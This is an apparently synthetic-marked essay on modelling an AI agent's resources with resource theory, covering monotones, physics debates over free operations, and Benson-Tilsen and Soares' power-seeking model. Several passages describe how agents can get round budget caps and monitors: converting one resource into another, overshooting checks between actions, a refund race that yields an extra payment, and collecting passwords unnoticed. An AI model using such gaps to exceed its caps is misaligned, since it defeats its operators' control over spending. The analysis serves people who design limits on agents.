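# Choosing the free operations when modeling an AI agent's resources

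## Resources, free operations and monotones

A resource theory describes mathematically what an agent can make out of what it has. It specifies which operations the agent can perform for free and determines which resources those operations can turn into which others. Physicists developed many of the best-known examples, mainly to study heat and quantum entanglement. *A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) gave a general definition that also covers chemical reactions, communication channels and ruler-and-compass geometry. The same definition can describe an AI agent, meaning a program built around a language model that acts over many steps without waiting for a person. Such an agent calls other software, delegates work to further agents and, in some deployments, spends money.

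People who deploy such agents often cap what they may use. Typical cases in Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) are a procurement agent that may spend at most $500 and a research coordinator that may make at most 100 paid calls to outside software. Ye and Tan begin *Agent Contracts* (2026) with a team that ran four research agents without a budget limit. Two of the agents fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 overruns by such agents. Another worry is that money, energy and computing power help an agent toward almost any end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore treats acquiring them as a gain in power, but notes that "any end" is an idealization.

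In practice a cap tends to be a list of separate numbers. A contract in Ye and Tan's scheme might allow an agent 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 50 calls to outside software, 10 rounds of iteration and $5.00 of outside spending. A monitor compares each count with its limit and stops the agent when any limit is reached. The monitor checks between actions, so a single large call can exceed a limit. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 tokens before the monitor stopped it.

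Better metering can narrow that gap, but even with perfect meters, an agent might get round a cap on one resource by converting another into it. An agent that has run out of computing time may still have money, which it can use to buy more. Zhu and Wang address this with a budget of several dimensions, in which no unit of one kind may replace a unit of another unless someone has separately authorized the exchange. This rule determines what the ledger permits, but whether the agent can bring about the exchange by another route depends on what it is able to do, which is the subject of a resource theory.

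### Bundles and conversions

A *bundle* is a list of the amounts of everything the agent holds at one moment. The example used throughout is an agent that holds d dollars, g GPU-hours (hours on the chips that run AI models) and r reports, so its bundle is (d, g, r). It starts with $100, 10 GPU-hours and no reports, or (100, 10, 0). The agent is an illustration, and the calculations about it don't come from a published source. Adding two bundles entry by entry gives the bundle for holding both at once.

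A *free operation* is a conversion that the modeler allows the agent to perform at no cost beyond its stated inputs, as often as it likes. The word "free" can mislead here. Writing a report uses up GPU-hours, and the model counts them; what the model does not charge for is the act of converting. Gonda (2021), in *Resource Theories as Quantale Modules*, describes free operations as those whose cost need not enter the accounts, whether for technological, fundamental or merely circumstantial reasons. The example agent begins with two:

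- it can discard any amount of any good;
- it can turn 2 GPU-hours into 1 report.

Treating discarding as a free operation is an assumption that does not hold for every resource. Coecke and Fritz's standard counterexample is nuclear waste, which nobody can get rid of without spending other resources. An unpaid debt would behave similarly for an AI agent. The example agent has no debts yet, so it can freely discard anything it holds.

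The *free set* is larger than the list of operations the modeler writes down. If the agent can perform two operations, it can also perform one after the other, or both side by side on different parts of its bundle. Coecke and colleagues therefore treat the list as a generating set, and take the free set to be everything that results from combining its members in sequence and in parallel. A modeler who lists two operations also makes all of their combinations free, including ones the modeler didn't consider.

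Bundle a is *convertible* to bundle b, written a → b, if some operation in the free set turns a into b. Coecke and colleagues require three properties of this relation:

- a → a, because the agent can do nothing;
- if a → b and b → c, then a → c, because the agent can carry out the two conversions in turn;
- if a → b and c → d, then a + c → b + d, because the agent can convert each part of a combined bundle separately.

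The properties don't require conversions to be reversible. The example agent can go from (100, 10, 0) to (100, 8, 1), but no operation on its list turns a report back into GPU-hours.

These properties don't determine which operations belong on the list. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015), which develops the same framework further, uses chemistry as an example. The bundles are collections of molecules and the conversions are sequences of reactions, but the theory is ambiguous until someone decides which reactions to allow. An industrial chemist can decide by looking at the equipment in the plant, but there is no comparable inventory of what an AI agent can do with a bank account and an internet connection.

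### Monotones

A *monotone* is a function M that assigns each bundle a number that no free operation can raise. If a → b, then M(a) ≥ M(b). Monotones are useful for ruling out conversions, including those that take several steps. If the agent passes through the bundles a₀ → a₁ → … → aₙ, then M(a₀) ≥ M(a₁) ≥ … ≥ M(aₙ), so it cannot reach a bundle with a higher value of M than the one it started with.

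Each step is a free operation, so M(a₀) ≥ M(a₁) ≥ … ≥ M(aₙ). The agent therefore cannot reach a bundle whose M exceeds M(a₀).

The argument does not depend on how clever the agent is, how many steps it takes or in what order it takes them. This makes monotones attractive for limiting a system whose plans cannot be predicted. A monotone bounds every plan in the free set, so the limit does not rely on a forecast of the agent's behavior, which could be wrong.

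The easiest monotones to work with are additive. An *additive monotone* assigns each good a fixed value and adds the values up, so that M(a + b) = M(a) + M(b). Coecke and colleagues illustrate this with a toy theory of apples and bananas in which the only operation is eating. The values of one apple and one banana determine the value of every basket, and neither can be negative, since eating a fruit must not raise the total. Because M is additive, an operation that turns x into y changes the total by M(y) − M(x), whatever else the agent holds. The modeler can therefore check each operation on the list just once, without considering the agent's other goods.

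For the example agent, four quantities suggest themselves. The table shows how each of them responds to the two operations.

| Quantity | Discarding | 2 GPU-hours into 1 report | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | falls or stays the same | no change | yes |
| g | falls or stays the same | −2 | yes |
| r | falls or stays the same | +1 | no |
| g + 2r | falls or stays the same | −2 + 2 = 0 | yes |

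Dollars are a monotone because no operation on the list produces them. The quantity g + 2r is an additive monotone that gives weight 1 to a GPU-hour, 2 to a report and 0 to a dollar. Writing a report lowers g by 2 and raises r by 1, so the total stays the same. If the agent could not discard anything, g + 2r would never change, and physicists and chemists would call it a conserved quantity, like the number of hydrogen atoms in a reaction.

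An agent that starts with the bundle (100, 10, 0) will never hold more than $100. It will also never hold more than 5 reports, since g + 2r starts at 10 and each report accounts for 2 of it.

The row for r matters most to someone writing caps. Even if the owner hands over no reports, the agent can make five. To keep the agent from ever holding more than 3 reports, the owner has to keep g + 2r below 8 at the start, a joint limit on two goods. A separate cap on each good, in the style of Ye and Tan's contracts, controls how much the agent can end up holding only if the amount of that good is itself a monotone. For other goods, the owner has to find a combination that is a monotone.

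### Why one monotone is rarely enough

A monotone can show that a conversion is impossible, but it cannot in general show that one is possible. For example, the agent cannot convert the starting bundle (100, 10, 0) into (100, 0, 6), because g + 2r would have to rise from 10 to 12, and it cannot do the reverse, because g would have to rise from 0 to 10. Yet any single numerical measure must give one bundle a higher value than the other or give both the same value. Coecke and colleagues therefore regard any one measure as a crude summary and the convertibility relation as more basic.

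The remedy is a *complete* family of monotones, one in which a → b holds exactly when no member of the family is higher at b than at a. Such a family always exists, because we can define a function for each bundle i that assigns 1 to every bundle convertible to i and 0 to every other bundle. Coecke and colleagues show that these functions are monotones and that together they determine the whole conversion relation. But there are as many functions as bundles, and computing any one of them requires already knowing which conversions are possible.

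If GPU-hours and reports are counted in whole units, the three monotones d, g and g + 2r form a complete family for the example agent, so the agent can reach a target bundle exactly when the target is no higher than the current bundle on all three. Suppose a target meets this condition. If it has no more reports than the agent already holds, the agent can reach it by discarding. If it has k more, the agent writes k reports using 2k GPU-hours. The condition on g + 2r ensures that enough GPU-hours are left to match the target, and the agent then discards any surplus.

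Nobody should expect this of a realistic model. *Undecidability in resource theory* (2021) proves that no general algorithm can construct a complete family from a set of free operations, though many particular theories do have a finite one. For a large class of quantum theories, *Is there a finite complete set of monotones* (2022) rules out any finite complete family whose members vary continuously and give a nonzero value to everything that is not free. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* gives an example closer to software, in which the holdings are computing machines and one machine can be converted to another if it can simulate it. No computable family is complete in this case, because such a family could be used to solve the halting problem (deciding in general whether a program ever stops).

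Valuing everything the agent owns in a single currency can hide a loss. *Currencies in resource theories* (2016) shows that in a theory with a currency, the cost of a bundle and its yield are always monotones but do not in general form a complete set. Suppose we use reports as the measure for the example agent. The most reports it can get out of a bundle is r + g/2, rounded down, which is a monotone. This yield is 5 for both the starting bundle and (0, 10, 0), where the $100 is gone, so an owner who tracked only the yield in reports would not notice the loss.

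An incomplete set of monotones is acceptable for setting limits, because each monotone is a valid bound by itself and an owner needs only those that separate the acceptable bundles from the unacceptable ones. Not every monotone is useful, however. For example, a function that assigns 7 to every bundle satisfies the definition but doesn't limit anything.

### What the guarantee assumes

The two-line proof is indisputable, so any doubt about a cap must be about the model. Gonda distinguishes assumptions built into the general framework, assumptions behind the description of the resources, and assumptions behind the choice of free operations, and thinks resource theories are especially good at exposing the last kind. For an AI agent, the guarantee depends on three assumptions in particular.

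**The list of operations is complete.** Suppose the example agent breaks this assumption by finding a way to write a report with 1 GPU-hour instead of 2. Each use then changes g + 2r by −1 + 2 = +1, and the maximum number of reports rises from 5 to 10. Similarly, a buyer for reports would let the agent exceed its limit on dollars. Zhu and Wang describe a more ordinary missing operation. A coordinator has permission for two payments and gives one each to workers A and B. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes the payment failed and refunds A's permission, which B then uses to pay again. A's original payment then goes through, and a budget for two payments has produced three. Every allocation followed the rule that the workers' shares must not exceed the total, but the rule did not cover the conversion made by the refund.

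**The boundary is closed.** The *boundary* separates the agent's holdings from everything else, and in a *closed system* nothing of value enters except through operations on the list. A user who tops up the agent's account out of goodwill breaks this assumption, even if the agent did nothing to prompt it. Zhu and Wang's theorem has a related condition, that the agent can reach a protected action only through the gateway that does the counting. The theorem doesn't cover covert channels or passwords the agent can use directly.

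**Every good that matters is counted.** The bundle (d, g, r) has no entry for the agent's standing with its customers. If the agent can trade that standing for dollars, the model will show dollars appearing from nothing, even though the agent has used up something valuable. An uncounted good can also be the one the owner should have limited. The example agent might stay at $100 and 10 GPU-hours for a month while it collects passwords, and every monotone in the table would still hold.

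The sections that follow test these assumptions on the example agent, adding to its list the things that real agents can do.

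## How physicists choose free operations

A monotone's guarantee depends on the list of free operations, so a modeler needs to know where such a list can come from. The laws of nature don't settle it on their own, because they allow many operations that a resource theory does not treat as free. *Quantum Resource Theories* (Chitambar and Gour, 2019) traces the restrictions to limits on what experimenters can do, the rules of a game, or the laws of physics themselves. Its everyday example is a camper with a stove but no refrigerator, for whom any ingredient that needs refrigeration is a resource.

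In entanglement theory, the physical situation determines almost everything about which operations are free. It determines somewhat less in thermodynamics, and so little in the theory of quantum coherence that physicists who agree on which states are free have proposed at least five sets of free operations.

### Two laboratories and a telephone

Suppose Alice and Bob work in laboratories far apart. Each can perform any operation that quantum mechanics allows on the particles in their own laboratory, and they can telephone each other, but they can't send each other particles. Physicists call what Alice and Bob can do under this restriction *local operations and classical communication*, or LOCC. The restriction reflects technology, because it is easy to make a telephone call but hard to send a quantum system a long way intact.

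The free states follow from the free operations. Alice and Bob can agree over the telephone to toss a coin and each prepare a particle according to the result, which gives them correlated particles. States that they can prepare in this way are *separable*, and all other states are *entangled*. This choice of free operations is convincing largely because one can describe the two laboratories without mentioning entanglement.

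Starting from the free states would not have settled which operations are free. Chitambar and Gour show that if the parties can discard systems and can turn any free state into any other, a set of free operations fits exactly one set of free states. One set of free states, however, can fit many sets of free operations. The largest of these contains every operation that never turns a free state into a resource. In entanglement theory, it includes swapping Alice's particle with Bob's, because two unentangled particles stay unentangled when swapped. But Alice and Bob can't carry out the swap just by working in their own laboratories and talking by telephone. The swap also entangles the two laboratories if each particle starts out entangled with a partner in its own laboratory.

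Some choices remain even for LOCC. It treats telephone calls as free, though the number of rounds of communication could itself count as a resource. As of 2019, nobody knew how to decide in general whether a given operation belongs to LOCC, so researchers often substitute a larger set. Whatever is impossible under the larger set is also impossible under LOCC. With four or more laboratories, LOCC is so weak that it can convert a typical state into only a vanishingly small fraction of the others. Chitambar and Gour conclude that an interesting theory then needs stronger free operations. Their argument rests on the theory's usefulness, since the laboratories can do no more than before.

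### One heat bath

The standard free operations in thermodynamics describe an agent next to a large heat bath at a fixed temperature T. A *thermal operation* has three steps:

1. The agent takes from the bath any system that is in equilibrium at temperature T.
2. The agent makes this system interact with its own in any reversible way that conserves their total energy.
3. The agent discards any part of the result.

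In equilibrium, the probability of finding a system in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Physicists call this the Gibbs state. They make it the only free state because a system in weak contact with the bath settles into it, and nobody can extract work from it, even by combining many copies. An unlimited supply of any other state, such as one from a second bath at a different temperature, would let the agent prepare every state as precisely as it liked, so the theory would no longer rule anything out.

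The bath still doesn't fully determine the free operations. A larger set than the thermal operations contains every operation that leaves the Gibbs state unchanged. Chitambar and Gour report that both sets allow the same conversions for states with no superposition of different energies. The larger set allows more conversions for other states. A modeler can therefore get some of the free operations wrong and still get every limit right, provided that the errors don't change which conversions are possible.

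Yunger Halpern (2015), in *Toward physical realizations of thermodynamic resource theories*, asks whether the free operations should better reflect what experimenters can do. Thermal operations include every energy-conserving interaction with any kind of bath, and some of the proofs use baths that grow without limit. Experimenters struggle to make many particles interact at once, cannot build every system a theorist can write down, and have finite baths. The theory also restricts some operations that experimenters may find easy. It treats work as a resource the agent must supply, including the work of strengthening a magnetic field. An experimenter does that work by turning up a current and may hardly notice the energy used, but switching the field quickly or shaping it precisely takes real effort.

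Yunger Halpern gives reasons both for leaving the free operations alone and for changing them. One reason to leave them alone is that laboratory techniques improve. The theory of quantum error correction seemed unrealizable when it first appeared, and experimenters have since built the foundations of one such scheme. A reason to change them is that thermodynamics grew out of practical work on steam engines, and physicists justify these resource theories partly by pointing to limits on laboratories. Physicists have also changed the list before, extending thermal operations to allow catalysts, such as engines and clocks, which make a conversion possible and come back unchanged. She also notes that the theory assumes a closed system, whereas light falling on a laboratory clock brings in energy that the model omits.

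### The dispute over quantum coherence

A quantum system can be in a superposition of two alternatives, such as 0 and 1, which is different from being in an unknown one of the two. *Coherence* is the presence of superposition relative to a chosen list of alternatives. Physicists describe a state by a density matrix, whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of the alternatives and whose off-diagonal entries record superposition. A state is *incoherent*, and therefore free, if all its off-diagonal entries are zero.

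This determines the free states once someone has chosen the alternatives. But de Vicente and Streltsov (2017), in *Genuine quantum coherence*, point out that the physical setting places no clear restriction on the operations. Coherence theory has no physical constraint comparable to the lack of a quantum channel between Alice and Bob.

The most common choice is the set of *incoherent operations*, which Baumgratz, Cramer and Plenio proposed. An operation may include a measurement with several outcomes, and for each outcome n a matrix Kₙ turns the state ρ into KₙρKₙ†, up to normalization. The operation is incoherent if it can be described by matrices that never turn an incoherent state into a coherent one. Because the condition applies to each outcome separately, nobody can turn an incoherent state into a coherent one by reading the measurement result and keeping only the favorable cases. In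 *A resource theory of superposition*, Theurer, Killoran and colleagues (2017) use the same kind of condition in a more general theory for this reason, while acknowledging that the choice is not unique.

Chitambar and Gour (2016), in *Are Incoherent Operations Physically Consistent?*, object that such definitions don't ensure that anyone can carry out the operations for free. To perform a general operation on a quantum system, an experimenter brings in an auxiliary system, makes the two interact and measures the auxiliary. Chitambar and Gour call a theory *physically consistent* only if the auxiliary state, the interaction and the measurement are all free as well. Incoherent operations fail this test, and the paper compares them to a car wash that is free only to customers who first buy an oil change across the street.

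Marvian and Spekkens (2016), in *How to quantify coherence*, give the example of an operation that checks which of two superpositions of 0 and 1 a system is in, |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, then prepares 0 for |+⟩ and 1 for |−⟩. Its output is always incoherent, so it counts as an incoherent operation. But nobody can build it from incoherent states, interactions and measurements, because an apparatus made of those parts cannot distinguish |+⟩ from |−⟩. More generally, incoherent operations put no limit on what an experimenter can learn by measuring, even though preparing a coherent state is not supposed to be free.

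Marvian and Spekkens consider a free set physically relevant only if some restriction on experimenters allows all of its operations and no others. They knew of no such restriction for incoherent operations, but they call their criticism inconclusive because someone might still find one. They propose instead the operations that give the same result whether one erases coherence before or after applying them. This choice excludes the odd measurements, but they concede that it also lacks a physical justification.

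Requiring every part of an operation to be free has a different drawback, because it leaves an agent able to do little more than find out which group of alternatives a system is in, relabel the alternatives, shift their phases and choose at random among such procedures. Chitambar and Gour call these *physically incoherent operations*. With them, the agent can convert one pure state (a state that is not a random mixture) into another involving the same number of alternatives only if both have the same probabilities in some order. For example, it cannot convert an equal superposition of 0 and 1 into one with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

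With many copies, the agent can turn weakly coherent states into maximally coherent ones at the best possible rate, but the rate for the reverse is zero. Under ordinary incoherent operations, the agent can turn a maximally coherent state into any other state of the same dimension, whereas under the narrower set it is the weakest coherent state. Chitambar and Gour conclude that a less degenerate theory requires relaxing physical consistency, and they then study larger sets. De Vicente and Streltsov reach a similar conclusion from another strict set, in which every operation must leave every incoherent state unchanged. These operations cannot create coherence however they are implemented, but they allow very few conversions with certainty.

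Even when physicists agree on what the resource is, their choice of free operations also determines which limits hold. Incoherent operations cannot increase the number of alternatives in a pure superposition. Chitambar and Gour prove that operations in the largest set, which contains every operation that keeps incoherent states incoherent, can increase that number. These operations can turn an equal superposition of two alternatives into a superposition of three or more, with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, exactly when √q₁ + √q₂ + √q₃ + … ≤ √2. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% meet this condition, since their square roots add up to about 1.40 and √2 is about 1.41.

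Specifying a physical situation resolves the disagreement. Marvian and Spekkens describe two parties who don't know how far apart their clocks are. The operations that one party can perform relative to the other's clock are exactly those that give the same result whether a time shift comes before or after the operation. These operations cannot turn an equal superposition of energy levels 0 and 1 into one of levels 0 and 2, whereas incoherent operations can do so by relabeling the levels.

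### Which criteria carry over to an agent in a market

Physicists use four criteria to choose the free operations. They ask whether the set follows from a stated restriction on an agent, whether someone could build its operations from free parts, whether combining them always gives another free operation, and whether the resulting theory allows some conversions and rules out others.

The strongest justification for a choice of free operations is a stated restriction on what the agents can do. Marvian and Spekkens note that Alice and Bob cannot build every LOCC operation out of reversible local steps, since such steps carry no messages, and that physicists accept LOCC anyway because the restriction behind it is so clear. An AI agent's free operations need a similar justification, which the example agent's list doesn't yet have. If the agent ran on a computer with no network connection, it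 could neither earn nor spend dollars, so leaving trade off the list would be justified. If it had an internet connection, leaving trade off would need a different justification. An instruction not to trade is not enough, because an agent with a bank account can disobey it, whereas Alice is unable to send Bob a particle.

Requiring a restriction to yield all of the operations and no others is stricter than an owner needs for setting limits. The list can include operations the agent cannot perform, which makes the limits looser but still valid. Leaving out an operation that the agent can perform may make the limits fail.

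Modelers of AI agents can also build operations from free parts to check for hidden inputs and outputs. Suppose each of the example agent's reports requires a $5 database search that the modeler overlooked. Starting from (100, 10, 0), the agent can make five reports but ends with (75, 0, 5), not the (100, 0, 5) that the model predicts. The limits of $100 and 5 reports still hold, because the model only made the agent look more capable than it is. If the computing provider instead pays the agent a $3 rebate for each report, five reports bring the agent to $115, and dollars are no longer a monotone. The modeler can replace d with d + 1.5g, which starts at 115 and doesn't change when the agent writes a report, since the 2 GPU-hours it uses are also counted as $3. Physicists worry mainly about hidden inputs, as in the car wash, but hidden outputs are the danger for someone setting a cap, because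 they can let the agent exceed it.

Closure under combination carries over in full, and it applies to goods as well as operations. In some models of Bell nonlocality (correlations too strong for any classical explanation), Chitambar and Gour report that two states can each be free while the pair is a resource. A market equivalent would be two single-use approval codes that release nothing separately but together release $50 to the agent. In an additive monotone that values a dollar at 1, the two codes' prices must total at least 50, so a modeler can't price both at zero just because each is useless by itself.

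Combining free operations includes repeating them, but some market operations work only once. If a shop pays each new customer a $10 welcome bonus, the modeler shouldn't list "receive $10" as a free operation, because the agent in the model could repeat it forever. The modeler should instead put one voucher in the starting bundle and let the agent exchange it for $10. This is accurate only if the agent cannot get another voucher by opening a second account.

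Physicists' demand for a non-trivial result carries over least well to AI agents. A physicist can enlarge a set of free operations that allows almost no conversions, as Chitambar and Gour did with physically incoherent operations, because the goal is a theory worth studying. An agent's owner has no reason to do this, since an agent that can convert very little is easy to limit. The owner also cannot remove an operation just because including it makes every limit disappear. If the agent can perform the operation, it belongs on the list, because without it the model would show limits that the agent does not have.

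## Where the free operations of an AI agent can come from

An operation belongs on the example agent's list if the agent can perform it, but "can" has several meanings. The agent's software may let it sell GPU-hours to a waiting buyer while its operator's contract forbids the sale. Physicists' restrictions come from the laws of physics, technical limits or the rules of a game. For an AI agent in a market, the corresponding sources are physics, the agent's software, and law and contracts. A modeler can also base the list on posted prices or records of what comparable agents have done.

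To compare these five sources, suppose the example agent has a web browser and a payment tool. A cloud provider sells GPU-hours for $3 each under a contract that forbids reselling them, but a marketplace buys them for $2 each. A client buys reports for $5 each. In a few recorded runs, similar agents got $20 from the provider by complaining. Every source's list of free operations includes discarding goods and turning 2 GPU-hours into 1 report. The table shows what each source adds.

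| Source | Operations it adds |
|---|---|
| Physics | write a report with fewer GPU-hours; move dollars from any account to the agent's |
| Software | send dollars to anyone; do whatever a website offers |
| Law and contracts | $3 → 1 GPU-hour; 1 report → $5 |
| Posted prices | $3 → 1 GPU-hour; 1 GPU-hour → $2; 1 report → $5 |
| Observed behavior | $3 → 1 GPU-hour; 1 report → $5; nothing → $20 |

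### What justifies each list

The longest list of free operations comes from physics and includes everything that can happen. *Resource theories of knowledge* (del Rio, Krämer and Renner, 2015) starts from the theory that allows every physically possible transformation, and treats all other quantum resource theories as restrictions of it. Nobody can change the physical list, although research may show that the modeler misunderstood it. But it is of little use for limiting money, because a bank balance is a record on a computer and no conservation law prevents that record from changing. Physics does limit how much computing a given amount of energy can support, but to apply this limit, the modeler has to know how much energy the agent could get.

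The software list is the closest equivalent to the missing quantum channel between Alice and Bob. If the agent has no tool for making payments, its attempts to pay have no effect. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent is always bounded by its action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing power, but within those bounds it can produce courses of action that nobody listed in advance. Foster contrasts this with a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares a group of computers with the configuration its developer wants and applies a known correction when they differ.

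The free set already includes every combination of the operations on the list, so it covers new courses of action that combine them. But a permission does not specify a conversion. "Open a web page" has no fixed inputs and outputs, because opening a page on one site leaves the agent's bundle unchanged, while on another it leads to the sale of a GPU-hour. The software list is therefore incomplete until the modeler adds what other people offer through those websites. The list can also change without the modeler noticing if an administrator grants a new permission, a supplier updates a tool, or a website adds a checkout page. A new checkout page does not change the agent's own configuration.

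Law and contracts determine what the agent's operator is entitled to do. This list is fairly easy to write, since a contract usually names the goods and the price, but it omits breaches. The marketplace will pay $2 for a GPU-hour whatever the provider's contract says, so the legal list is too short to support a claim about what the agent can obtain. It might support a claim about what the agent can keep, if someone reliably detects and reverses breaches. The list may also include operations that the agent's software does not, such as claiming a refund or arranging a loan, which the operator can do without the agent. Legislators and courts can change the list, and so can a supplier with the right to amend its terms or an employee of the operator who signs a new contract.

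Posted prices fit the mathematics most easily, because each offer specifies what goes in and what comes out. Coecke and colleagues suggest thinking of a monotone as a consistent set of market prices, with M standing for "market". A good's buying price need not equal its selling price, as *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* notes, although the gap may disappear for a business that trades on a large scale. In the example, a GPU-hour costs $3 but sells for $2. AI agents may find computing power especially easy to trade, since GPUs can pass from one agent to another, while people can't reassign their brains, as *Beyond the Sum* (2025) observes.

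This list is justified because someone has publicly offered to make each trade on it. However, the client may want only ten reports. A model used to set a cap can safely leave out that limit, but it can't safely leave out gifts, refunds, negotiated prices or theft. Prices can also change at any time. At present, the agent pays $6 for the two GPU-hours it needs to write a report and sells the report for $5, so it loses $1 each time. If the client starts paying $7, the agent gains $1 each time and can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

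Past behavior can reveal operations that nobody thought to list, such as getting $20 by complaining. If a comparable agent has done this, it is possible, even if the permissions and contracts suggest otherwise. But the absence of an operation from the record is only weak evidence that agents can't perform it. Suppose 1,000 recorded runs include no sale of GPU-hours on the marketplace. If the runs are independent and alike, this is still consistent with a rate of about 0.3% per run at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, the next 10,000 runs would include about 30 sales. The runs may also not be alike, because the company that supplies the underlying language model can replace it with a more capable version. The old records would then describe an agent that is no longer in use.

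### Currencies depend on the free operations

Posted prices make it tempting to value everything the agent owns in dollars. Whether this works depends on the free set, as the definition of a currency in *Currencies in resource theories* makes clear. The paper takes the free operations to be the transformations that a particular agent is able to carry out. A currency is then a set of standard bundles, such as amounts of money, with two properties:

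- the agent can convert one amount into another exactly when the first is worth at least as much as the second;
- the agent can obtain every good of interest for some amount of the currency, and can sell it for some amount, which may be zero.

The *cost* of a bundle is the least money the agent needs to obtain it, and its *yield* is the most money the agent can get for it. With the posted prices above, a report costs $6 and yields $5. If the yield of one bundle exceeds the cost of another, the agent can convert the first into the second by selling one and buying the other. For example, three reports yield $15 and four GPU-hours cost $12, so the agent can now turn three reports into four GPU-hours, which it couldn't do with its original two operations.

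The yield of a bundle can never exceed its cost. If it did, the agent could buy the bundle and resell it at a profit, turning less money into more and violating the first property. When the client raises its price to $7, the agent can turn $6 into $7, so dollars are no longer a currency in the paper's sense. A modeler who starts by assuming that money measures the agent's wealth has therefore already assumed that the free operations can't turn less money into more.

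The terms of a conversion can also depend on how much money the agent has. A rich customer might get a discount that a poor one doesn't, or a buyer with only a large banknote might overpay because the seller has no change. *Currencies in resource theories* defines the *balance* of a conversion as the largest change in money the agent can achieve while carrying it out, given the money it starts with. Suppose the cloud provider lowers its price to $2.60 per GPU-hour for accounts that hold at least $200. The balance for obtaining ten GPU-hours is then −$26 for an agent with $200 and −$30 for an agent with $100.

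Such a discount can make a cap hold for one agent and fail for another. If the discounted price falls to $2.40, an agent with $200 can make a report for $4.80, sell it for $5 and repeat this forever. The example agent can't start this cycle, because from (100, 10, 0) it can reach at most $125, by writing and selling five reports. The paper calls a currency *fair* if the terms don't depend on the money held. It also notes that an agent that could borrow for free would gain nothing from having more money of its own.

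An agent's knowledge also affects what it can do. Del Rio and colleagues use the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who opens and closes a small door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon knows every particle's position and speed, so it can collect the fast particles on one side and extract work from the temperature difference. Someone who knows only the gas's temperature, pressure and volume could operate the same door but wouldn't know when to open it.

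To describe such cases, del Rio and colleagues represent an agent's knowledge as the set of states it considers possible. A conversion counts as possible only if a single operation reaches the target from every state in the set. Suppose the example agent has two discount codes, only one of which works, and the shop accepts only one attempt. If the agent knows which code works, it can convert that code into $10. If it doesn't know, it might guess correctly, but it has no operation that produces $10 whichever code works. Its tools are the same either way, so a list of tools wouldn't include this difference.

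### Rationality does not supply the list

A modeler might hope to avoid choosing a list of free operations by assuming that a capable agent behaves rationally. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the usual form of such arguments, which are called *coherence arguments*. The first premise is that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will behave like expected utility maximizers. Many people who make this argument then conclude that such agents will tend to acquire power and resources.

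In the simplest version, an agent with $100 and circular preferences pays $1 to move its files from host A to host B, $1 to move them from B to C, and $1 to move them from C back to A. The files are then back on host A, and the agent has $3 less. After 33 rounds it has spent $99.

The argument requires something that works like money, in that payments add up across decisions and having more is better when everything else is equal. Without these two assumptions, going round in a circle is not a loss, since the agent may simply like moving its files. The argument therefore presupposes at least one good whose loss counts as waste, but it doesn't determine which goods to count or how the agent can convert them. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the more basic objection that the argument's first premise is false because no theorem of the required kind exists. Whether or not modelers accept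 the argument, they still have to list the goods and conversions themselves.

### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) is the best-known attempt to derive an agent's drive to acquire resources from a formal model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends on its current state and that action.

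The agent also holds a set of resources R. At each step it can allocate a separate part of R to each region, and the allocation Rᵢ determines which actions are available in region i. The resources that come back, Tᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ), depend on the allocation, the action aᵢ and the region's state sᵢ. The agent's holdings at the next step are whatever it left unallocated, together with everything that comes back:

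R′ = (R − R₁ − … − Rₙ) ∪ T₁(R₁, a₁, s₁) ∪ … ∪ Tₙ(Rₙ, aₙ, sₙ)

Holdings are sets rather than amounts, so $100 would be a hundred distinct dollars. The model can also represent technology as a resource that makes an action available without being used up. A strategy is *feasible* if the agent has the resources each action requires when it takes that action. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds these values up and chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total.

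The functions Tᵢ, together with the rules for which actions an allocation makes available, serve as the list of free operations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave them almost entirely unspecified. Resources have no owners in their model, so buying a GPU-hour from someone and stealing it are both actions in the region where that person lives. They differ only in what the agent puts in, what it gets back and what happens to the region. Other agents appear only in how a region responds.

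The paper concludes that the agent will trade with people only as long as trading brings it more than taking their resources by force or other means. This is true in the model, but it assumes that taking is feasible. A modeler who used only posted prices could not make this comparison.

The theorems concern regions that the agent is indifferent to or cares about only a little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in one region a *cheap lunch* if every step returns all the resources it uses and at least one step returns something more. They prove three results:

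1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy extracts new resources from the region.
2. If the extra resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts new resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

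For example, suppose the agent can achieve a value of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources, and the region's own state can make a difference of at most 3. The third result then applies if a cheap lunch lets the agent achieve more than 13 elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate at least as much. Solar panels don't strictly meet the definition, because building them does not itself return the energy used. Buying something and reselling it at a profit fails for the same reason, unless the modeler treats the purchase and the sale as a single action.

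In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and turns the cell permanently into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It values each region by its final number of 1s, multiplied by a weight for that region.

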